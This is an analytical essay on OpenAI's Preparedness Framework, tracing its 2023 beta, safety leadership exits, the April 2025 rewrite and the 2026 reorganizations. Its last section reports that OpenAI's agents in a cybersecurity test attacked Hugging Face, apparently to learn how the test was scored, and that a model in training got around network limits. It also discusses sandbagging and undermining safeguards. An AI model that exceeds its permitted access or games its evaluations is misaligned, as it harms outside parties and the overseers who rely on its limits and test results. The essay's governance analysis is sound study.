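OpenAI published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (Beta), on 18 December 2023. Several of its safety leaders left afterwards, with the main departures between May and August 2024. OpenAI did not change the framework during this period and replaced it in April 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces the Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry |
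| 17 November 2023 | The board fires Sam Altman, the chief executive |
| 21–22 November 2023 | OpenAI agrees to bring Altman back |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the beta framework |
| 14 May 2024 | OpenAI announces Ilya Sutskever's exit |
| 15 May 2024 | Jan Leike announces his exit (last day 16 May) |
| 17 May 2024 | Bloomberg reports the end of the Superalignment team |
| 28 May 2024 | The board creates the Safety and Security Committee |
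| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Mądry out of Preparedness |
| August 2024 (by the 26th) | John Schulman leaves for Anthropic |
| 16 September 2024 | The committee becomes independent of management, and Altman leaves it |

### The Preparedness team and the board crisis

OpenAI had announced its Preparedness team by 26 October 2023, about three weeks before the board crisis began. Das (2023), in *AI's DEFCON Team*, reported the announcement at 12:27 p.m. Indian time on 27 October, which was just before midnight on the 26th in San Francisco. Obsolete dates the team to December, probably because the framework came out that month.

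OpenAI announced the team in *Frontier risk and preparedness* and asked it to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" covering tests for dangerous abilities, protective measures and oversight. The team was also to track risks from persuasion, cybersecurity, autonomous replication, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The framework published in December covers the same subjects, so OpenAI had decided to write something like it at least 22 days before the crisis. The crisis may have affected the framework's wording or publication date, but it can't have been the reason OpenAI started work on it.

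On 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had removed Altman because he was "not consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, the chief scientist and co-lead of the Superalignment team, sat on the board, and Fortune (2024) later called him a key player in Altman's removal.

Aleksander Mądry, the head of Preparedness, seems to have quit for a few days in protest or sympathy. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentioned three further departures that day, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the research director. When Altman returned, OpenAI published a message in which he thanked "Jakub, Szymon, and Aleksander" for rejoining. The first name matches Mądry's but doesn't prove that Altman meant him. Mądry was certainly in the post on 6 December, the date of the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) to a US Senate forum.

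The crisis ended on 21 or 22 November 2023, depending on the time zone. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, reported Altman's return at 1:51 a.m. on 22 November in New York, when it was still 21 November in San Francisco. OpenAI formally reinstated him on 29 November, according to *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023). The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats, and Altman wrote that he and Sutskever were discussing how Sutskever could continue working at the company.

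Whether the crisis was about safety is disputed. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the old directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI released only a summary of the findings, so outsiders can't check the evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, told Goldman that the crisis "sealed the deal" for him because it removed three directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work. Both accounts could be right, since the directors may have fired Altman for other reasons and the board may still have lost much of its interest in safety when they left.

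The main list of safety leadership changes excludes the crisis because chief executive is not a safety post and Mądry was gone for less than three weeks. But the crisis is an obvious confounder for everything that happened at OpenAI in the following year.

### What the beta framework required

In the December text, OpenAI defined four risk categories and four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Low meant that a risk was not yet a significant problem. The table summarizes the other three levels. A model could reach several of them in more than one way.

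| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by halving the time a key task takes | Develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help | Finds working exploits in all kinds of software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| CBRN weapons | Gives experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Lets someone with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | Lets anyone create a known threat, or an expert develop a highly dangerous new one |
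| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person able to change opinion across a country | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Model autonomy | Completes chains of tasks and acquires resources, such as a rented server | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself outside OpenAI, or does AI research with no human involved |

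OpenAI called these levels "speculative" and expected to refine them. It planned to record each model's ratings on a Scorecard, both without and with safeguards. The rating with safeguards determined what OpenAI could do next, and a bad result in any one category would trigger the limits.

| Highest rating with safeguards | Could OpenAI release the model? | Could OpenAI develop it further? |
|---|---|---|
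| Low or Medium | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes |
| Critical | No | No, except to make it safer |

If a model's rating without safeguards reached High, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to protect the model against theft.

In one of the framework's examples, a newly trained model rates High for persuasion. OpenAI can't release it until safeguards lower its rating to Medium, and must also protect it from theft by foreign disinformation groups. Under this rule, OpenAI can still release some very capable models. Limiting access to trusted users could count as a safeguard, so OpenAI might have judged a model too dangerous for the public but safe enough for selected customers.

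For these ratings, OpenAI promised to test versions of a model that it had specially trained for the misuse in question. It would test before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. For Critical risks, it also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to.

The Preparedness team ran these tests and kept the Scorecard up to date. It also forecast when models might reach higher levels, because some safeguards take a long time to build. The team was to report each month to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), company leadership and the board, and could ask the SAG for an urgent review if a severe risk developed quickly. The SAG was also to call for a safety drill at least once a year, and independent auditors were to check the test results.

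Any team could propose amendments to the framework, and the SAG advised on these and on each case. As in version 2, the chief executive or a designee made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. The board received the paperwork automatically.

This rule gave the board considerable power on paper, but OpenAI published it in December 2023, a month after the previous board had used a stronger power. That board had fired the chief executive, and the decision was reversed within days. Of the four directors who remained after the firing, only D'Angelo was still on the board. A new director would have had good reason to wonder how the chief executive would respond to being overruled.

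Mowshowitz, an outside reader, welcomed the document in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023) and thought it better than expected, but saw other weaknesses. Mowshowitz found it vague in several places, judged the Critical thresholds too high, and thought it would work only if OpenAI honored its spirit.

### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023, according to OpenAI's update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. That amount was fixed, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more.

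The team lost both its leaders in one week. On Tuesday, 14 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Pachocki would succeed him as chief scientist. Leike announced his exit on Wednesday and worked his last day on Thursday, according to ABC17 News. On Friday, he explained why he had left. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Some members moved to other groups, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024).

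News of the dissolution came after the resignations, but this doesn't show when OpenAI decided on it. Sutskever and Leike each decided on their own to leave, but the two resignations and the dissolution were so close together that they should not count as independent evidence.

Sutskever made no complaint in his farewell and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Altman told staff that Sutskever was going to work on something personally meaningful. Leike was much more critical. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring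 and preparedness.

*Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a running log on the forum LessWrong, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen an exit agreement that barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for life. On 18 May, Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said that OpenAI had never used it, that he hadn't known about it, and that he was embarrassed. Anyone who left before then had a financial reason to stay quiet, so a friendly farewell that week was weak evidence that someone had left on good terms, and a count of public complaints may be too low.

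Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also replied to Leike on 18 May, though the log's author thought they said very little. OpenAI (2024) was more specific three days later in a statement for the AI summit in Seoul. It wrote that safety work had always happened across the company and that investment in it would only increase. It also repeated the rule against releasing models rated above Medium and promised more time for safety testing before major launches. The statement didn't address Leike's complaint about computing power, but it shows that OpenAI still publicly supported the beta framework's release limit five days after Leike's last day.

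### A new committee and further exits

On 28 May, the board formed the Safety and Security Committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named nine members. Four were directors: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other five ran parts of the company: Mądry, Pachocki, Lilian Weng (safety systems), Schulman (alignment science) and Matt Knight (security). Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. OpenAI had recently started training its next frontier model, and the committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes.

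Fortune (2024) predicted that Altman's place on the committee would attract scrutiny after Leike's criticism. The article also wrongly described Sutskever and Leike as former members of the committee, which the board created only after they had left. A reader relying on the article could easily list departures from the committee that never happened.

By the end of August, two of the five staff members had left their safety jobs. Mądry was reassigned in July, a few days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety concerns, according to Obsolete, which cites The Information. OpenAI made no announcement, so it is safest to give only the month. When Candela took over the Preparedness team, Tejal Patwardhan began managing its daily work.

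A former senior employee told Obsolete anonymously that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power, but this is one person's opinion. His move probably matters more for the framework than the better-known exits in May, because his team maintained it.

Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August. According to the LessWrong log in May, he would probably take over the Superalignment work from Sutskever and Leike. If he did, he held the job for 15 weeks at most, since on 26 August Goldman listed him among those who had left.

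Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of these researchers had left. He said in the same article that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained, a loss of 47%. If each of these approximate numbers were off by two, the loss could be anywhere from 36% to 56%.

Kokotajlo had quit in April, so he must have learned about the later exits from other people. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman names eight researchers who left, including Schulman. This supports Kokotajlo's general account but doesn't confirm his total, which also depends on who he thought was working on AGI safety. Some members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar research.

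He described the exits as "people sort of individually giving up" and did not claim to know everyone's reasons. He said he left because he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. He also thought that AGI safety researchers were being sidelined and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. In a reply that Fortune added the next day, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about the risks, but it did not offer a different count.

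OpenAI announced the results of the 90-day review on 16 September, 111 days after forming the committee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee became an independent part of the board, with Zico Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Kolter had joined the board on 8 August, when OpenAI (2024) said he would also join the committee. Altman, Taylor and all the staff members were no longer on the committee. OpenAI later declined to tell Obsolete why Altman had left.

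Fortune (2024) presented the change as an increase in power, because the committee could now delay a launch over safety concerns until OpenAI had dealt with them. The full board already had the power to reverse decisions under the beta framework, so the committee's independence was probably the bigger change. Altman no longer helped supervise decisions that he or his designee had made. A drawback was that the heads of OpenAI's safety teams lost their seats, and the committee would have to rely on briefings from management and regular meetings with safety staff.

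This tightened oversight but left the beta framework's text unchanged, so it belongs with the separate documents and not in the main count of revisions. OpenAI also said it had reorganized its research, safety and policy teams, but didn't say which ones. That statement is too vague to date the reorganization or classify it as a safety leadership change.

### What the order counts against

Sutskever, Leike, Mądry and Schulman all still worked at OpenAI when it published its first safety framework in December 2023, and Mądry ran the team responsible for it. Sutskever left 148 days later. This order is evidence against the idea that the loss of safety leaders allowed OpenAI to write a weak first framework.

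A loosened framework is also an unlikely reason for any of their resignations, because OpenAI had not loosened it. They could have objected to a draft, but neither Leike nor Kokotajlo mentioned one. Kokotajlo came closest to complaining about the framework, but he objected to something OpenAI did outside it, which was to oppose SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. He saw this as a betrayal of a plan he recalled from 2022, in which AI companies would promise how to respond to dangerous capabilities and those promises would become a model for laws.

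Leike's complaint was also about what OpenAI did in practice. A company can leave every promise in its framework unchanged while giving the people who carry them out less computing power or influence. If OpenAI did this, comparing versions of the framework would not reveal it.

The departures of 2024 could still have influenced the next version of the framework. They all came before it, since OpenAI (2025) was still describing the beta framework's limit on further development as its policy in February 2025. Mądry's reassignment is the most plausible influence. In the September announcement, between 47 and 77 days after his move, OpenAI said it was establishing an "integrated safety and security framework" that the new committee would approve. OpenAI didn't say when the work had started, so it may have planned the new framework before it moved him.

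The board crisis could also have contributed to the exits and to later changes in the framework. Kokotajlo's account supports the link to the exits, at least in his own case, although he had started to think about leaving before November 2023. The crisis can't explain why OpenAI decided to have a framework, because the company had already asked the Preparedness team to develop one in October 2023.

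## What had changed at OpenAI before version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025?

OpenAI replaced the beta of its Preparedness Framework with version 2 on 15 April 2025. In the seven months before, the company closed its AGI Readiness team, and the heads of safety systems and preparedness both left their posts. The table shows how long before version 2's publication each change happened.

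| Date | Change | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Miles Brundage announces his exit and the end of the AGI Readiness team | 174 |
| 8 November 2024 | Lilian Weng announces her exit from safety systems (last day 15 November) | 158 |
| Between 15 November and 31 December 2024 | Johannes Heidecke succeeds Weng | 105 to 151 |
| About mid-February 2025 | Sandhini Agarwal starts leading the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | About 60 |
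| About 24 March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stops leading Preparedness | About 22 |

### The exits of Brundage and Weng

Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that on Wednesday, 23 October, he announced he would leave that Friday after more than six years. He also disclosed that OpenAI was disbanding his team. According to Quartz, the team's economic researchers moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members went to various teams. Brundage passed some projects to the new Mission Alignment team. At least one member of his former team later left OpenAI, telling colleagues that they no longer saw a place there for this kind of policy research.

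In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage called his role at OpenAI "essentially my dream job", but he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He accepted that a company will set some limits on what its researchers publish, but found OpenAI's too restrictive by the time he left. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. None of this was a complaint about the Preparedness Framework, but he had already told the executives and the board what he thought the company needed to do, so he may have had objections that outsiders never heard.

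Weng had been vice president of research and safety since August, and more than 80 people worked on safety systems under her. News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, gives her last day as 15 November and says OpenAI was still planning how to fill her role. She later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. Heidecke, who had been at OpenAI since 2021, took over as head of safety systems before the end of the year, according to WIRED.

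OpenAI filled Weng's post internally within about seven weeks and kept her team, but it disbanded Brundage's.

### Quiñonero Candela's move

Candela's job was the one most closely tied to the framework. He led Preparedness for about eight months before moving to healthcare work, a change OpenAI did not announce. In the LinkedIn post that Obsolete found, he called himself an "intern" and wrote that he was building things again, 11 years after he had last contributed code.

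A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had recently consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Agarwal, the group's chair, was in charge of deciding which safeguards a model needed. Several teams handled the rest of the preparedness work, and Candela would probably stay involved in some way. Obsolete reported no successor as head of preparedness.

The text of version 2 fits this account. Under the beta, the Preparedness team maintained the risk ratings and reported on them every month. Version 2 gives no duties to a team of that name. The SAG and an unnamed leader of the safety organization oversee the framework's "design, implementation, and adherence". OpenAI seems to have reorganized its staff and then written rules to match, so Candela's move and this part of the revision may both come from one decision.

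The beta had created the SAG 16 months before version 2, which gave the group more of the work. Obsolete also wrote, incorrectly, that version 2 introduced the group.

OpenAI published version 2 shortly after Obsolete had asked it for comment. The reporter's questions could have affected the hour of publication but little else, because OpenAI had been working on the document since at least early February and was about to release a new model, o3.

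### Comparing the beta with version 2

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Loosening |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Tracked | Research category | Loosening |
| Model autonomy | Tracked | AI self-improvement still tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication become research categories | Loosening |
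| Hiding abilities in tests; undermining safeguards | Not listed separately | Research categories | Tightening |
| Choosing which risks to track | The fewest "tripwires" needed to catch any catastrophe OpenAI could reasonably envision | A risk must meet five criteria | Unclear |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical | Unclear |
| High capability | No release until safeguards bring the rating down to Medium | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Unclear |
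| Critical capability | No further development, except for safety, until safeguards bring the rating down to High | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Unclear |
| Rivals' models | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards | Loosening |
| Models used in tests | Specially trained for the misuse in question | Rarely refuse requests; special training only where relevant | Loosening |
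| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including when effective computing power more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | Loosening |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the ratings | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible | Loosening |
| Safety drills | At least yearly | No requirement | Loosening |
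| Reports to the board | Arrive automatically | The board's safety committee can require them | Loosening |
| Use inside OpenAI | Release rules cover outside use | Rules also cover some agents used only inside the company | Tightening |
| Publication | No promise to publish results | OpenAI publishes results and its reasons for each major release | Tightening |

Version 2 tightened some parts of the framework and loosened others. The change log at the back omits several of the changes that loosened it. The log lists the end of safety drills, but not the end of monthly reports to the board or of the rule on doubled computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had reviewed the beta, warned readers not to rely on the log.

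OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the five criteria and, in the company's view, often needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI promised to deal with persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. These measures suit ordinary propaganda but do much less about the beta's Critical level, a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Mowshowitz argued that such a model could do irreversible harm, because the people it had persuaded would not want to reverse it.

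In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous researcher defended the change by arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. This is a good reason to doubt the old test results, but OpenAI could still have kept persuasion as a research category, as it did with other risks it couldn't yet measure well.

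OpenAI promised to study the risks in its research categories and develop ways to measure them, but set no High or Critical thresholds. Three of the five categories came from the beta's tracked list: nuclear and radiological threats, long-range autonomy, and self-replication. OpenAI said it moved them because nuclear work involves classified information and its ideas about how autonomy could lead to severe harm were not mature enough. The two new categories are sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse in tests, and undermining safeguards. The research categories have some practical effect. For instance, if a model is sandbagging, OpenAI must find a way around it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

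The old rule for High capability named a rating that a model had to reach. OpenAI had planned to measure that rating by running the same tests again with safeguards in place, a method it called "flawed" in 2025. A model trained to refuse could do well on such a test even if a determined attacker could get around the refusals. In version 2, OpenAI lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, matches safeguards to each, and sets a threshold for how well each safeguard must work. This is a better method, but OpenAI chooses the thresholds case by case and the framework gives no figures for them, so outsiders can't tell from the text how strict the new rule is.

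Version 2's halt on developing models with Critical capability looks stricter than the beta's because it has no exception for safety work, but OpenAI can lift it once it has *specified* adequate safeguards, although other passages also require it to protect the model during development. The beta also called for dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start Critical-risk tasks unless someone told it to. Under version 2, OpenAI can argue instead that its monitoring would stop a misaligned model or that the model lacks the access to cause harm. OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard and expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

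The thresholds moved in different directions:

- In cybersecurity, the Critical threshold became easier to reach. A model had needed to find working exploits across all software projects, and now "many hardened real-world critical systems" are enough. The duties therefore start sooner, which is a tightening.
- In AI self-improvement, the Critical threshold became harder to reach. Fully autonomous AI research had been enough under the beta. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, which is a loosening.
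- In biology and chemistry, the direction is unclear. OpenAI fixed the comparison at the tools of 2021, so the threshold no longer rises as AI tools improve. But a model that helps an expert develop a new, less dangerous threat no longer counts as High on that ground alone.

Mowshowitz pointed out that several generations of models could arrive during the months spent confirming faster progress. OpenAI's example of such progress is a new generation in four weeks, so three months of confirmation would allow about three generations. OpenAI calls faster progress a lagging indicator and treats the superhuman agent as the early one, but an AI that already outperforms human researchers is also a late warning.

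### What the rival-release clause allows

The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI can then change the safeguards it requires for that type of risk, but only if it confirms the facts, announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

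OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarized this as a response to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that only develops one.

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework doesn't support this. Its clause on rivals applies only if the rival also lacks comparable safeguards, and it covers adjusting OpenAI's safeguards, not permission to release. OpenAI could release a Critical model with adequate safeguards whatever its rivals did.

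The same article contrasted version 2 with an earlier promise not to release anything above "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the two versions are closer than the article suggests.

Critics told Goldman and Kahn that the clause would encourage a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thought the race was already speeding up, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competition really drove the company's decisions. OpenAI had already given this concern about a race to the bottom as its reason for promising to stay more protective than the rival.

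That promise may not be worth much if the rival has almost no safeguards. The limit on overall risk is more demanding, but it gets easier to meet in the situation the clause covers, because once a dangerous model is widely available, OpenAI can argue that a second one adds little risk. Mowshowitz accepted the basic logic, but wanted OpenAI to name the rival and wanted a trusted third party to compare the safeguards.

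Under a less noticed passage, which may matter more, the SAG also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. OpenAI didn't attach the clause's conditions to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could affect a decision without any public notice that OpenAI had adjusted its requirements.

### How critics judged the whole document

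OpenAI gave four reasons for rewriting the framework. Its models would soon pose meaningful risks of severe harm, so it needed to plan safeguards across the company. Advances in reasoning let it release models more often, which required automated tests. More companies were building frontier models, and the field had learned from its first year or so of safety frameworks.

Many reviewers saw both progress and retreat in version 2. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, called it "clearly better but underspecified". The review welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but found the proposed safeguards against them inadequate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that the company had updated the framework at all, but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments"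 because it no longer required tests on specially trained models. The texts of the two versions support him on this. Version 2 mentions such training only as an example of what OpenAI should do if it plans to release a model's weights.

Mowshowitz thought the new version was worse overall. He objected most to treating danger as a list of known risks, each with its own safeguards, because a system more capable than its developers might cause harm in a way they hadn't listed. The beta had addressed "unknown unknowns" separately.

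Coggins and colleagues examined what version 2 requires. They sorted its provisions by strength, from actions it "allows" to those it "demands", and compared its scope with 24 types of AI risk from an MIT database. They found that the framework requests some evaluation for three types and some research for another three, but demands neither for any type. Their main reason for finding no demands is that the chief executive can bypass the SAG, and the board may intervene but doesn't have to.

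This is a fair account of how weak the guarantees are, but it reveals little about what changed in April 2025, because the beta also let the chief executive decide without the SAG. The study's claim that version 2 "encourages" the release of models with Medium capabilities is less convincing, and "allows" would have been more accurate. Models rated Medium could already be released under the beta, and OpenAI removed that level because it had no practical role in the work.

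The study also wrongly describes Altman as co-leading the board's Safety and Security Committee. It cites the May 2024 announcement, but he had left the committee in September 2024. The board's oversight was therefore more independent than the study suggests, although it was still optional.

OpenAI's framework no longer requires persuasion tests before release. OpenAI wrote that it would continue to study how persuasive its models are, but it didn't say whether it would do so before each release. Goldman and Kahn therefore went too far when they reported that OpenAI would stop assessing persuasion before release.

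OpenAI came closest to replying to the objections when Obsolete asked about a different issue, a Financial Times report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. The spokesperson pointed to the new framework and said that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous", which doesn't answer the objections to particular clauses.

### When OpenAI drafted version 2, and who wrote it

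OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, dated 7 February 2025, that it was "actively working on a revised version" for publication later that year. Candela changed jobs about 45 days later, so his move can't have prompted the revision. Brundage and Weng had left before the update, but OpenAI didn't say when the work began, so it may have started while they were still there.

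In the document, OpenAI credits Meta's February 2025 framework with helping to shape the five criteria. The passage that removes persuasion links to an edition of the Model Spec dated 12 February. OpenAI was therefore probably still working on both passages in mid-February or later, when Candela had at most six weeks left in the job.

Version 2 lists no authors. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing it, and he is the only person the company has publicly linked to the drafting. Under the beta's rules, the SAG had to review the changes before the chief executive or a designee approved them. Agarwal probably oversaw that review as the SAG's chair. OpenAI hasn't published the SAG's recommendation or any earlier draft, so outsiders can't tell which clauses Candela supported, or whether anyone changed them in the three weeks between his move and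 publication.

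## How do OpenAI's safety reorganizations of 2026 line up with its promised framework rewrite?

After Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stopped leading Preparedness in March 2025, OpenAI seems to have had no head of preparedness for about ten months. It began a public search for one in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, as TNW noted, citing The Verge. In July, OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, and its AI agents attacked another company. By mid-August, Scandinaro had moved to other work. OpenAI promised in August to change the Preparedness Framework, but it seems not to have published a new version by December 2026.

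| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February | Scandinaro becomes head of preparedness | Leadership |
| 10 July | Wired reports Johannes Heidecke's exit and the merger of safety with research | Leadership |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | Incident |
| End of July | OpenAI divides preparedness work by subject (the Financial Times' date) | Leadership |
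| 7 August | OpenAI says its Astra model may be Critical for cybersecurity and pauses some work on it | Practice |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses wider training pauses and promises to "evolve" the framework | Practice and promise |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Practice |
| 20 September | A model in training gets around network limits, and OpenAI stops work on its most capable models | Incident and practice |
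| 29 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safer training | Separate document |
| About the end of September | David Robinson leaves | Borderline leadership |
| 29 October | OpenAI revises its Model Spec | Separate document |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes a post on managing risk from training to release | Separate document |

### The July reorganization came before the attack

Heidecke's work at OpenAI had included testing for dangerous capabilities, so his exit mattered for the Preparedness Framework as well as for product safeguards. Mark Chen's memo put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one.

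Chen told staff that safety work should be integrated with frontier model development and have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to TNW. On this view, safety researchers who join a project at the start can change how the company trains the model, while a team that first sees the model shortly before launch can do little except approve or delay it.

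Unnamed critics cited by TNW objected that a safety team inside a research organization has less independence and less power to delay a product. Glaese's title now covers both sides of any disagreement over a delay, so she may have to settle privately what two executives would otherwise have taken to someone above them.

No other safety leader's exit has a firm July date. Fidji Simo, the chief of applications, stepped down that month for health reasons but did not hold a safety post. Chloé Bakalar, the ethics lead, had left by mid-August, but that job did not mainly concern severe harm from AI, so the main list omits the exit, as it does Joshua Achiam's.

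The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts a widely used collection of AI models, began the day after Wired's report and ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents in the test, about 700 of which joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

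Because Chen's memo came first, the attack can't have caused Heidecke's exit or the merger. TNW wrote in August that the breakout had gone on for months before anyone caught it, which would put the reorganization in the middle of the incident but doesn't fit OpenAI's dates. But if the Financial Times is right about when OpenAI divided the preparedness work, the company already knew about the attack by then and could have been reacting to it.

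### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported on 17 August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The newspaper did not withdraw its report. The two accounts do agree on other points.

| Question | Reported account | OpenAI's reply to TNW |
|---|---|---|
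| Does the team still exist? | No | Yes |
| Who handles the separate risks? | Senior staff in existing teams, with different people for biology and cybersecurity | Research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement |
| Who is in charge of them? | Not stated | Saachi Jain |
| What does Scandinaro do now? | He studies the implications of AI that helps to build better AI | Not mentioned |
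| When did this happen? | End of July | Not mentioned |

Both sides therefore accept that OpenAI has divided the work by subject, but they disagree about whether the people doing it still form a team. Both could be describing the same arrangement, since a group can keep its name and a common manager while its members work in different parts of the company. OpenAI could settle much of the disagreement by saying who leads the Preparedness team and who belongs to it. Its reply said the research leaders report to Jain, but she is responsible for safety more broadly.

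The spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". This could be shorthand, or OpenAI could have stopped looking for someone else. The company doesn't seem to have announced a permanent successor to Heidecke.

Some later coverage presented the team's closure as fact, including another article from the same outlet, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (The Next Web, 2026), published on the day of the denial. The Next Web also quoted Jan Leike, the former co-lead of Superalignment, complaining to the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety for "shiny products", a phrase he had used when he resigned in May 2024. He had been gone for two years, so his comment is weak evidence about a change in July 2026.

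TNW raised the concern that no single team could now see all the risks together. It wrote that under the old structure a named team "owned that call" when a model reached a critical threshold, but this overstates the team's power, since it could not block a release. The risk is more that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) will receive three separate assessments and nobody will notice a danger that falls between them. But TNW also pointed out that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that specialists who sit with the engineers may find problems sooner.

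Scandinaro's move counts as a reassignment whichever account is right, because he went from leading a safety team to a narrower job. He had been head of preparedness for about five months. OpenAI doesn't seem to have named a successor, although its Frontier Governance Framework gives the head of preparedness a role in proposing updates.

It is less clear whether there were one or two leadership events in July. Dividing the work by subject fits Chen's wish to bring safety closer to model development, so it may have carried out the decision in the memo. OpenAI described the change as streamlining, and TNW linked it to the company's preparations for a stock market listing, which would suggest a separate decision. A count of events should give both totals until more is known.

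### What OpenAI stopped, and what the framework already required

Astra's possible Critical rating was a separate problem from the attack on Hugging Face. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that Astra had not been involved in the attack. Internal tests and expert opinion had persuaded the company that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in the model. The post, published on 7 August, dates this conclusion to "last night", although OpenAI later gave 7 August as the date of the decision. The company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent.

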